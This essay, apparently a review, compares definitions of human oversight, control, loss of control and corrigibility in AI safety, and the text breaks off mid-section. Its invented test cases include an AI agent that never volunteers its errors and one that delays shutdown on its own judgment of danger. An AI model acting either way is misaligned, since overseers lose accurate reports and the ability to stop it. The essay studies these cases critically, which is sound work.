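# Defining Human Oversight, Control and Corrigibility in AI Safety

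## What is disputed about oversight, control and corrigibility

Researchers, companies and lawmakers use the terms human oversight, control and corrigibility when they discuss how people can keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Human oversight is the activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce harm. Control is people's ability to direct what happens. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept or assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The word comes from ordinary English, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws a comparison with an incorrigible employee, who does not change in response to criticism but whom the employer can at least dismiss.

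Most people in the field would accept these outlines, but they disagree about the exact conditions. The disagreement matters in practice because the terms now appear in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report. Loose wording also makes evasion easier. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a regulation that did not cover systems in which a human played a role, which gave people a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining further.

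### Three conflicts in usage

Researchers define oversight and control differently. Suppose a radiologist finds and corrects a mistake in an AI-generated report on a patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this example to illustrate real-time oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call it control. They use "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, and reserve "oversight" for review after the event and for policy and governance. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to exercise oversight over a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour, which makes oversight part of control. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that their own distinction can shift depending on what counts as the system. A quality inspector at the end of an automated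 production line is an overseer if "the system" means only the production line, but is part of the system if the term also covers the inspector.

Definitions of loss of control conflict too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of the most influential. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If engineers could not shut down a model on Monday, but knew how to recover it and did so on Wednesday, only the Code's definition would cover those two days. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found this difference in *The Loss of Control Playbook* when they compared the two definitions, which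 they chose because both came from large consultations.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is further from both. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require control over the AI. A population that chooses its own goals and reliably gets the food it wants could then be in control even if nobody can command the AI systems that run the supply chain.

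Researchers disagree about what corrigibility requires. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, described an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. Elliott Thornley later took up a narrower shutdown problem. His agent shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that did so would violate Thornley's conditions but meet Thorstad's. Neither philosopher is defining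 corrigibility as a whole, but the dispute also affects the wider term, because *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) includes not causing the button press among the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and values

These conflicts are not all of one kind, and they need different remedies.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings. As *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains, engineers usually use "control" to mean managing a running system's behaviour towards a desired outcome. Chin and colleagues clearly mean something else. "Human in the loop" is even more ambiguous. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, report that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least certain about and to a manager who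 could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They propose keeping the phrase for a person whose contribution the system needs to produce an effective decision. A human on the loop, by contrast, can correct or stop a system that otherwise runs without them. Ambiguity is fairly easy to fix in principle, because a writer can state which meaning is intended or use two words.

Vagueness is harder to resolve. A vague word may have a single meaning, but its boundaries are unclear. For example, no exact height separates tall people from the rest. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and described a very wide spectrum of phenomena. Technically, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails already counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues sort such events into three degrees but do not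 intend the boundaries to be exact. Oversight is vague in the same way. Baum and Laux require it to reduce risk "substantially", but there is no ground truth for what is safe enough. People can set a boundary by decision or measure the degree without setting one, but they will not find an existing boundary by studying the word more closely.

Other disagreements are about values and can persist even when people agree on meanings and facts. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2022 argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that control is not always good: self-control usually is, but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI systems may not be good either. Vacek replied a year later that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is desirable.

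A definition can also depend on value judgments. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a human "vigilant" if she requests shutdown whenever she would be worse off, in expectation, if the agent continued than if it stopped. Anyone who applies this definition must first decide what is good or bad for her, and Carey and Everitt describe the concept as value-laden.

A single argument may mix all three. Two people may disagree about whether an official who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions "oversees" it. They may be using the word in different senses, or they may share a sense and differ on how much attention is enough. Or one of them may think that a human presence in the decision is valuable in itself, even if it catches no errors. For example, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg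 names human agency and autonomy, alongside risk mitigation, among the objectives of oversight.

### Necessary, sufficient and typical

A necessary condition is one that every instance must meet, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself to make something an instance. The ability to intervene is plausibly necessary for human oversight, but it is clearly not sufficient, since a person who has a stop button but no view of the system can intervene without overseeing it. A strict definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Writers usually mark such a definition with "if and only if", as Baum and Laux do for the human in the loop. Critics can challenge it with a genuine instance that lacks one of the conditions, or with something that meets every condition but is not an instance.

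A typical feature is weaker than a necessary one, because most instances have it but some do not. Flight is typical of birds, for example, but penguins are birds and cannot fly. Disputes are often about whether a feature is necessary or only typical. Gaube and colleagues hold that human oversight does not arise incidentally, and that an organisation must explicitly assign people to the role and train them. At the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar in Germany that led to their framework, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about "everyday oversight", in which ordinary users investigate and call out the failures of algorithms on the platforms they use. Nobody assigns these users to the role, so if Eslami's usage is sound, assignment is typical of oversight but not necessary for it.

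Her usage, though, counts as evidence only against a definition that is meant to match how people talk. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives one such definition, saying that human oversight in its more targeted sense usually refers to personnel who oversee AI systems during run time. This is a claim about usage, so it is true or false, and a reader could check it against the literature.

Other definitions propose how a term should be used, and Baum and Laux are open that theirs do this. They deliberately skip a broad survey of what others have meant, and defend their terms as apt, intelligible across disciplines and fruitful in practice. Philosophers use the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact and useful one. Showing that people currently use a term differently doesn't refute a proposed definition, but a proposal that departs too far from current usage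 will be hard to understand.

Manheim and Homewood partly describe how the terms are used and partly propose how they should be used. They start from management research, in which Cullen and Brennan (2017) found that some definitions treat control, monitoring and oversight as interchangeable, and conclude that control "can only refer to" actions before or during deployment. This would be hard to defend as a description of usage, since many writers use the words differently, but it has considerable merit as a proposal because it separates preventing failures from detecting and repairing them later, which require different people and tools.

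### Four test cases

Four invented cases help to show where the definitions part ways.

1. A clerk must approve every decision that an AI system makes on benefits. Her office has assigned her to the role, she sees each decision, she has the authority and the means to reject it, and she means well. But she has ten seconds for each decision, she cannot recognise errors, and her managers judge her on speed.
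2. An engineer watches a system that runs by itself. He has everything the role needs except the ability to recognise a failure from the display.
3. An AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) stops whenever people tell it to, but never volunteers its own errors.
4. An AI agent reports its errors and invites correction, but finishes a step before stopping when it judges a sudden stop dangerous.

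A clerk who must approve every benefit decision before it takes effect is in the loop. Baum and Laux deny that this alone makes her an overseer, because she could click "approve" every time without genuine judgement. Lauber-Rönsberg counts human approval of outputs among the kinds of involvement that contribute to the aims of oversight, but notes that the AI Act's concept of oversight is narrower.

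The engineer is on the loop, and the only defect in his oversight is that he cannot tell when to use his stop button. Gaube and colleagues make the capacity to intervene depend on understanding when action is needed, so on their view the button gives him little of that capacity. He may still deserve some credit, because he could use the button if a colleague phoned to tell him that something had gone wrong.

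The silent agent appears to meet all of Thornley's conditions, provided that it does not keep quiet to avoid the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt also require the agent to ensure that the human requests shutdown when it is needed, and operators who never hear of an error may not know to ask. The case of the agent that finishes its step depends largely on whether it could be shut down safely. *ARCHES* describes not resisting shutdown, in particular "when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to execute", and the delay looks more excusable where no such procedure exists. But the agent itself judges the danger, and an agent with poor judgement could always find one more step to finish. Carey and Everitt further require that shutdown should not leave the human worse off, which suggests that the fault may lie earlier, in starting a step that nobody can safely interrupt.

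### Five views and the question of compensation

There are five main views about what kind of definition these terms should have. Some people want a strict definition, with conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A second group wants a graded definition, under which a thing has the property to a degree, on one or more scales. A third group thinks a single underlying property produces and explains all the visible signs. A fourth prefers a cluster definition, which lists typical features and requires enough of them but no particular one, an approach with roots in Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. A fifth group thinks no single definition will do, either because reasonable people will always dispute the term or because different purposes need different definitions.

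These views disagree about whether strength in one feature of an overseer can make up for weakness in another, or for its absence. For example, the relevant features might be these six: assignment to the role, a view of what the system does, authority, the means to intervene, good intentions and the ability to recognise errors. The engineer has all but the last. If the ability to recognise errors is a necessary condition, he is not an overseer, however good the other five are. A graded definition may or may not let the other five compensate. Scoring each feature 0 or 1 and taking the average gives him 5/6, or about 0.83, while taking the lowest score gives him 0.

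A cluster definition that requires any five of the six features includes both the engineer and the clerk, who have the same five. This will look wrong to anyone who thinks the clerk is worse placed because of her ten seconds and her managers' targets. Adding enough time and sound incentives to the list separates them, since the engineer then has seven of the eight features and the clerk has five, but someone has to justify the choice of features.

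Those who believe in an underlying property treat the features only as evidence of it. Prompt stopping and candid reporting might both come from one disposition to accept correction. One agent's silence and the other's delay would then be reasons to doubt that the disposition exists. Other signs could outweigh that doubt, but no number of signs could replace the disposition if it were missing. Those who fit the definition to the purpose have to ask how the answer will be used. A regulator who wants somebody to catch wrong benefit decisions may not let any other feature make up for a failure to recognize errors, while a researcher comparing two dashboards may accept an average across the features.

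## Strict conditions: definitions of human oversight

The main attraction of defining human oversight by a strict list of necessary conditions is that an inspector can check each condition, decide whether an arrangement qualifies, and name whatever is missing. If the definition required only human involvement, an organisation could meet it by putting a person next to an AI system. Under the strict definition, an organisation whose overseers can't spot errors doesn't qualify, even if it employs three of them or they are unusually senior. Human oversight is the term for which researchers have worked out strict definitions most fully.

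There is some reason to define human oversight strictly. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and that organisations sometimes shift the blame for failures onto individual overseers. Baum and Laux cite work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who found that giving people algorithmic risk assessments could make their decisions worse or less fair, even though the decisions were formally theirs.

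### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main objective of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. Usually there must be an available action that can avert the risk, and the person must be able to perform it, know when to perform it, and want to. From this they derive four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They define a person's oversight as effective if and only if the person meets all four.

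Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the system or its effects. The means depend on the setting. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. A person who can only watch the harm happen doesn't meet the condition. Neither does a person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an office that ignores objections by default.

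Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation in which they have to decide. They need to understand roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Without this knowledge, a working stop button is of little use. The knowledge can be imperfect, as long as it is enough for the overseer to achieve the objectives of the role.

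A person has self-control if they can decide on any of the courses of action open to them and then follow through. Someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may lack it if so little happens that no normal person could stay attentive. The oversight then fails even if they have all the right buttons and know exactly when to press them. Lack of sleep can have the same effect. The condition is harder to apply to an overseer who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a worker. They have surely been effective, but it is not obvious that they decided anything. Sterz and colleagues count the reflex as a real decision, and offer a slightly different wording of the condition for readers who disagree.

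Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, chiefly the intention to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. The clearest argument for including them is the case of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overwrites the results of highly ranked applicants of colour. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but he uses them to cause the harm he is there to prevent.

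The paper argues well that each condition is necessary, by showing how a risk would get through without it. It is less clear how much the paper establishes in claiming that the four are jointly sufficient. The claim is plausible, but partly because of how the conditions are worded. If an overseer by definition knows enough to achieve her objectives, and also has the power, self-control and will to achieve them, little is left that could make her ineffective. Requiring "sufficient" knowledge leaves open the hard question of how much knowledge is enough.

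Sterz and colleagues also connect the conditions to moral responsibility. On the account they adopt, which draws on earlier philosophical work, a person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. An effective overseer is then a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The racist is responsible for what he does but lacks fitting intentions, so he is not an effective overseer. Someone who lacks the knowledge to catch errors isn't morally responsible for catching them, even if catching them is their job, and this is a reason not to make them a scapegoat. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this notion of responsibility directly to law, where definitions vary widely.

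Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps an overseer meet the conditions, rather than as a condition itself, because a competent overseer is more likely to have the knowledge and self-control that the role needs and to use her power well. They treat training, motivation and time in the same way. Time pressure mostly damages epistemic access, but in extreme cases it can also remove causal power, if the option to override disappears before anyone could press the button. Accountability may make an overseer more attentive, but it may also discourage her from overriding the system if every override means filing a report that she would struggle to justify.

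### Gates, switches and overseers

Baum and Laux define a person's place in a decision process separately from that person's fitness for the job. A human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if and only if every default run (one in which nobody outside the process steps in) generates a decision, but in at least one possible run the human intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides the decision or the process itself.

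They describe the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. A well-known scale of automation published in 2000 shows the difference. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the human is absent, the computer therefore does nothing at level 5 but carries out its suggestion at level 6.

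The causal role of someone who watches without intervening therefore depends on whether the rules require a sign-off. If they do, the decision cannot proceed without that person's approval, however routine the signature has become. If they don't, a watcher who stays silent makes no causal difference to that particular decision. Baum and Laux still think such a watcher serves a purpose, because the watcher would have stopped a faulty decision, and much of effective oversight consists of being ready to do so.

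Neither position makes someone an overseer. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be systematically prepared for the role, able to watch the system knowingly, and able to step in where this is needed to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They again use "if and only if". They also add "and if, then because" to all three definitions, so meeting the condition must be the reason the person counts, rather than a coincidence.

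Baum and Laux then claim that oversight implies an on-the-loop role, in which the overseer isn't a necessary link in the default chain and can intervene without taking part in every decision. The wording of the definition alone doesn't imply this, because someone could be well prepared, watch closely and stop every bad decision, and still have to approve every good one. Their conclusion depends on an added premise, which they treat as true by definition, that supervising a process means standing outside it.

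The premise is less restrictive than it sounds. Suppose a colleague of the clerk also has to approve every benefit decision, but has half an hour for each one and the training to find mistakes. It would be odd to deny that she oversees the system. Baum and Laux can accept that she does, because they allow one person to hold two roles. She is part of the process when she approves a decision and outside it when she checks for mistakes.

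Keeping the roles apart matters in practice because they conflict. A person who has to act before anything can happen loses some of the distance that oversight needs, and is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence. Baum and Laux suggest either adding an independent overseer at a higher level or building the system to show when the approver's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

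Being outside the causal chain doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. She can override its priorities and adjust its alarms, so she is clearly on the loop. But after long use, the system's predictions have changed her own sense of which patients are in danger, and she may no longer be able to see what the system misses. They argue that effective oversight requires an ability to assess the system that is at least partly independent of it. Their definition of an overseer doesn't mention independence, which is probably best read as part of the requirement that the overseer can reduce risk.

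### Where oversight ends and control begins

Gaube and colleagues offer a looser working definition, in which human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. Gaube and colleagues measure success separately from the definition, by how much the oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

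The activities can take place at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people halt, modify or override single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, a developer might notice over many cases that a model's performance is drifting and retrain it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. The layers describe roles, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, corrects its output and reports a recurring fault can be both a user and an overseer.

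Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight differently, classing operational measures before or during use as control, and later review and governance as oversight. They build on older definitions from management research, in which control is the capacity to initiate, constrain or terminate action, while oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. Their definition of oversight also includes incentives to avoid future failures, such as liability for harm.

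This explains the conflict over the radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report. Gaube and colleagues count her work as real-time oversight, but Manheim and Homewood should count it as control. However, Manheim and Homewood blur their own distinction. Their category of "active oversight" includes people monitoring a system in real time and either intervening or fixing the failures they find, and they explain that the overseer then uses oversight to trigger control. On the most charitable reading, the radiologist oversees while she checks the report and controls when she corrects it. That is consistent, but it splits a job that one person does in one sitting, and a hospital would still have to make sure she can do both parts.

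The distinction works better for tasks that different people do at different times. A bank may reverse a fraudulent payment days after it went through, and a regulator may fine a company for an accident, but neither act stops the original failure. Manheim and Homewood insist that such measures cannot prevent a loss of control over an AI system. This is easier to forget when one word covers everything from a stop button to a fine. Gaube and colleagues can also make the same distinction using their layers.

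AI agents may take dozens of small actions an hour, and a person who reviewed every action would lose the benefit of having an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should also oversee such agents before they act. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an agent handle her correspondence. She gives it a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

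The inspection matters because some harms are visible only across many actions. The agent might decline several meetings, each for a good reason, and by the end of the week have turned away mostly students who wanted supervision. The head of the group cares about mentoring but has never written that down. She notices the omission when she looks at the declined meetings together, and then changes the agenda.

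Manheim and Homewood would most naturally call the limits she sets in advance "control" and keep "oversight" for her reading of the records. Baum and colleagues call the whole cycle "oversight". They also think this cycle has to complement intervention while the agent is running, since the agenda determines when the agent must call for a human.

Baum and colleagues set three requirements for oversight, all of which must be met. The head of the group must be able to express her agenda as reasons that can give way to other reasons, she must be able to compare the agent's record with that agenda, and her revisions must reach the agent reliably and in time. A system that produces a million justifications that no human could read fails, even if every one of them is correct. A system with a well-written agenda and an easily inspected record also fails if nobody can update the agenda in time. Baum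 and colleagues conclude that if current technology cannot meet the requirements for a high-risk agent, people should delay deploying it rather than relax the requirements.

Anticipatory oversight is a difficult case for the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The head of the group doesn't know about most of the agent's messages when it sends them, so she seems to lack epistemic access to any single message. Baum and colleagues reply that she has to answer instead for whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks demanded. She can meet the four conditions for that task without meeting them for each message. This reply seems right, but it means that nobody can apply the conditions until they have specified what the person is supposed to oversee.

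The broad agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks. Kevin Baum is an author of all of them except Manheim and Homewood's, and several of his colleagues worked on more than one. Baum and these colleagues have developed one line of thought over several years, rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

### The clerk and the engineer

The clerk has ten seconds for each benefit decision and cannot recognise errors, and her managers judge her on speed. The engineer has everything his role needs except the ability to recognise a failure from the display.

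| Definition | The clerk | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Not effective: no epistemic access, with the other conditions under pressure | Not effective: no epistemic access |
| Baum and Laux | In the loop, but not an overseer | On the loop, but not an overseer |
| Gaube and colleagues | Ineffective, perhaps only symbolic, oversight | Ineffective real-time oversight |
| Manheim and Homewood | Human control in form, with a "veneer" of oversight | Active oversight in form, without the ability to detect failures |

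None of these researchers accepts either arrangement as it stands, mainly because they think neither good intentions nor a working stop button makes up for being unable to tell when something has gone wrong. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the *sine qua non* of all oversight, and cite autonomous weapons, where putting a human in the loop does not prevent mistaken use.

The list of conditions also helps identify a remedy. If the engineer cannot recognise a failure, the remedy depends on the cause, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish three. The relevant information may never reach his display, in which case he needs a better display. It may be presented so badly that he does not notice it, and an alert might help. Or he may notice it but misread it, which calls for training or clearer standards for what counts as a fault.

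More time alone won't help the clerk if she wouldn't recognise an error even in half an hour. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, she still has causal power despite her managers' targets if she can reject a decision and suffer only a bad appraisal, since an unattractive option is still a real one. She also still has good intentions. But a person with conflicting duties, here speed and care, may gradually adopt intentions that no longer suit the overseer's role. Her position could therefore get worse without any change in the system she is supposed to oversee.

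A strict definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't rank the cases it excludes. The clerk and the engineer both fail, and on the strictest reading they fail for the same reason, although most people would think the engineer is closer to success. Someone who wants to know which of the two to help first, or whether the clerk's office has improved since last year, needs another measure.

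### Objections and replies

Baum and Laux's classifications depend on where one decision process stops and the next begins. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm every lane change, chooses its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For braking, the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand. The clerk's case is more troubling because the same act seems to have two classifications. She is in the loop if the process is issuing benefit decisions, since no decision takes effect without her. But if the process is producing recommendations, the system finishes it without her and she can override the result, which looks like an on-the-loop role. Baum and Laux use the word "decision" for any kind of output, including recommendations, so they can't reject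 the second description by saying that a recommendation isn't a decision.

Manheim and Homewood accept this dependence and build it into their definitions, each of which applies "with respect to a decision process". This is fair, because whether someone is the eldest child also depends on which family one means, but once that is settled the answer is yes or no. They add that drawing the boundary is partly a management decision, though one with real consequences for how people run the system. An organisation could still draw the boundary wherever the result suits it. For benefits, the sensible place is the point at which a decision starts to affect the claimant, which makes the clerk a gate. Moving the boundary would change only the label for her role and wouldn't make her an overseer, because she can't recognise errors.

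Another objection is that strict definitions still depend on matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and Baum and Laux require a "substantial" reduction in risk. Sterz and colleagues agree that effectiveness comes in degrees, and say that calling someone effective means they are effective enough for the context. They say the vagueness is deliberate, because different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power. They don't specify how much is enough, a question Baum and Laux take up in other work.

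The definitions remain strict despite this concession because they require every condition to be met, even if the boundary of each is blurred. Manheim and Homewood also suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If a team reviews every decision, detects no errors and could repair 90 per cent of those it detected, its score is 1 × 0 × 0.9, which is 0. As long as no rate is zero, however, a high rate can compensate for a low one. If two teams review every decision, one that detects 90 per cent of errors and repairs half of those scores 0.45, and so does one that detects half and repairs 90 per cent of those. Both teams would fail a strict definition that required at least 60 per cent on each rate.

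The thresholds may still allow a limited kind of compensation, because how much the engineer needs to know depends partly on what he can do. If he can stop the system safely and without losing anything, he can stop it whenever something looks odd, so he needs only a rough sense of when something is wrong. If a needless stop could injure someone, he needs to know much more before he acts. Greater power to intervene safely therefore reduces the knowledge he needs, but he still needs some, because an engineer with no idea when to stop the system could do no better than press the button at random.

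The last objection is that a definition requiring oversight to work excludes bad oversight. People naturally say that a bank's oversight of its traders was poor, and poor oversight is presumably still oversight. Under such a definition, "ineffective oversight" is a contradiction, and nobody can study why oversight fails.

Sterz and colleagues avoid this by defining effectiveness separately. Their much weaker working definition of oversight is the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They admit that this makes their paper less helpful for deciding whether something is human oversight. Gaube and colleagues likewise include the goal of reducing risk in their definition and assess success afterwards, so oversight that fails to reduce risk can still count as oversight.

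Baum and Laux are more exposed to the objection, since they define an overseer partly by the capacity to reduce risk. But a well-prepared overseer who misses an error still has that capacity, so she is still an overseer on their account, and researchers can study why she missed it. They exclude only people who were never in a position to catch the error, and they do so deliberately, because they treat human oversight as a normative category, a role that someone has to be fit to fill. This departs from ordinary usage, in which the clerk's office could be said to have very bad oversight. Baum and Laux would say that the office has no human overseer, and Sterz and colleagues would say that its oversight is ineffective, but both would be describing an office where people who apply for benefits have no protection against the system's mistakes.

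## Matters of degree: definitions of control and of its loss

A strict definition can't record partial progress, such as giving the clerk a little more time. Many writers on control want a definition that can, so they ask how much control people have, which people have it, and over what.

### Why nobody has complete control

The simplest argument for treating control as a matter of degree is that nobody completely controls anything complicated. Chin and colleagues give several reasons. No one can be certain of reaching a goal, and no process for pursuing it is free of failures. No system can cope with every possible disturbance from its environment. People who delegate work also give up some power. If control had to be complete, no government would control its own ministries, so AI systems could not take that control away.

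Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, do accept a conclusion of this kind. They argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, never control it, and they recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit how the system already works. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement involves observing a system and shaping the conditions in which it operates, which is much of what they mean by control. Their reply is fair, because anyone who gives up the word "control" still needs a word for the difference between a ministry that can carry out a policy and one that can't.

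Control is also relative to people and to levels. A delivery company may reliably get parcels to customers on time without deciding how its drivers take a corner, while a driver controls the truck but has no say in the company's prices. Control seems to be both relative and a matter of degree, which are separate properties. Being an aunt, for example, is relative, since a woman is an aunt to some people and not to others, but it doesn't come in degrees.

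According to *Signals in the Noise*, the early literature on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either remaining under human control or not. More recent work adds intermediate and chronic forms. The threshold view suits a sudden takeover by a superhuman system, but it is less useful to a company that wants to cut the time it takes to stop its AI agents from an hour to a minute.

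### Meaningful human control

One influential account of partial control grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners worried about an operator who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him to. Like the clerk, he is in the loop but has little control. They called for "meaningful human control", and researchers have since applied the phrase to self-driving cars and surgical robots.

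The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of meaningful human control in 2018, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, particularly moral ones, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

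Suppose a delivery robot slows down near a child. It meets the tracking condition in this respect, because it responds to the child's safety as a reason to slow down, even though nobody ordered it to at that moment. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, an engineer at the manufacturer understands how the robot recognises children and accepts responsibility for how well it does so. People can therefore exert meaningful control over a system they aren't operating, as Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

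The theory is strict in that meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. A robot that always behaves well still fails the tracing condition if nobody can answer for it, and a robot that ignores children fails the tracking condition however conscientious its engineer is.

But each condition can also be met more or less fully. A robot may respond to most but not all of the relevant reasons, and an engineer may understand it well or only roughly. Calvert describes work from 2024 in which he and his colleagues estimated how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. Some of these people can be far from the car. Designers exert control when they change the car, regulators when they change the rules, and drivers when they gain experience. Calvert finds it striking that an earlier framework for autonomous weapons considered only the operator. Researchers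 also arrange human reasons on a "proximity scale", on which a driver's reason for turning right is proximal and society's interest in safe roads is distal.

When several people share control, it matters whether one person's share can make up for another's. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, so a careful designer might satisfy it for a car whose driver is half asleep. That may be enough for dangers the designer foresaw, but not for one that only someone in the car could notice. Similarly, the engineer's system might meet the condition through its designer, although the engineer can't tell when the system has failed. In the clerk's case, responsibility may trace back to the managers who set her ten-second limit, if they understand how it affects her decisions. It is better to hold them responsible than the clerk, but that doesn't help a claimant whose application the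 system wrongly rejects. The claimant's entitlement to the money is a reason to approve the application, and neither the software nor the clerk responds to it.

The tracking condition also leaves open which reasons count. Suppose a driver wants to speed because she thinks she is late for an appointment that is actually tomorrow. A car that tracked her motives would speed up, while a car that tracked the reasons she really has would keep to the limit. The theory draws on philosophical accounts of responsibility in which a person lacks control if he can't act on good reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction, for example, acts on his desires but can't act on his reasons to stop. This suggests that the car should track good reasons. Several engineering papers have instead built on drivers' intentions and plans, which are at least easier to observe, but a car that follows intentions will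 follow foolish ones too. If it follows good reasons instead, it will sometimes overrule its driver, who may not feel that a human is in control at all.

### Whose control, and over what

The phrase "meaningful human control" is ambiguous as well as graded, because each of its words has several readings.

In the phrase "meaningful human control", "meaningful" may describe the human. Someone with no medical training isn't suited to control a tool that reads X-rays, however much time they have. It may instead describe the control. A driver who needs several seconds to take in the road after an alert has little meaningful control in an emergency, and so does an official who can overrule a "high-risk" label on a traveller but can't find out why the software applied it. Or the phrase may refer to control over things that are meaningful in life, such as what counts as a good film or a good job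 candidate. People may want to keep such judgements for themselves even if a machine would make them more consistently.

"Human" may refer to a style of control, as when chess players distinguish a human move from a computer's. The tracking condition comes close to this reading, since a system could respond to human reasons without anyone taking part in a particular decision. More often "human" refers to a person, who could be the designer, the operator, a government official or someone the system affects. That person could control the system's outputs, its training data, or the settings in which organisations may use it.

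None of these readings is a lesser degree of another. A government that keeps face recognition out of schools has a great deal of control over where people use the technology and none over any particular match. It would be odd to average the two and call the result half control. Anyone who wants to measure human control has to say who is supposed to have it, and over what, before asking how much they have.

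### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues answer this by starting from people's goals. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they also require that the goals not be a foregone conclusion. Faster-than-light travel isn't plausibly attainable. A lottery win is possible, but nobody can reliably achieve one without cheating. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does.

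They distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal, which can be a person, a company or a looser group, from the "system" it uses to achieve the goal. They then describe four aspects of being in control. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI system to make sure it always has enough insulin.

The pharmacy must be able to set goals and change them, for example if a better drug becomes available. It also needs a working control loop of sensing the situation (counting the stock), deciding what to do (choosing what to order), intervening (placing the order) and sensing again (checking what arrives).

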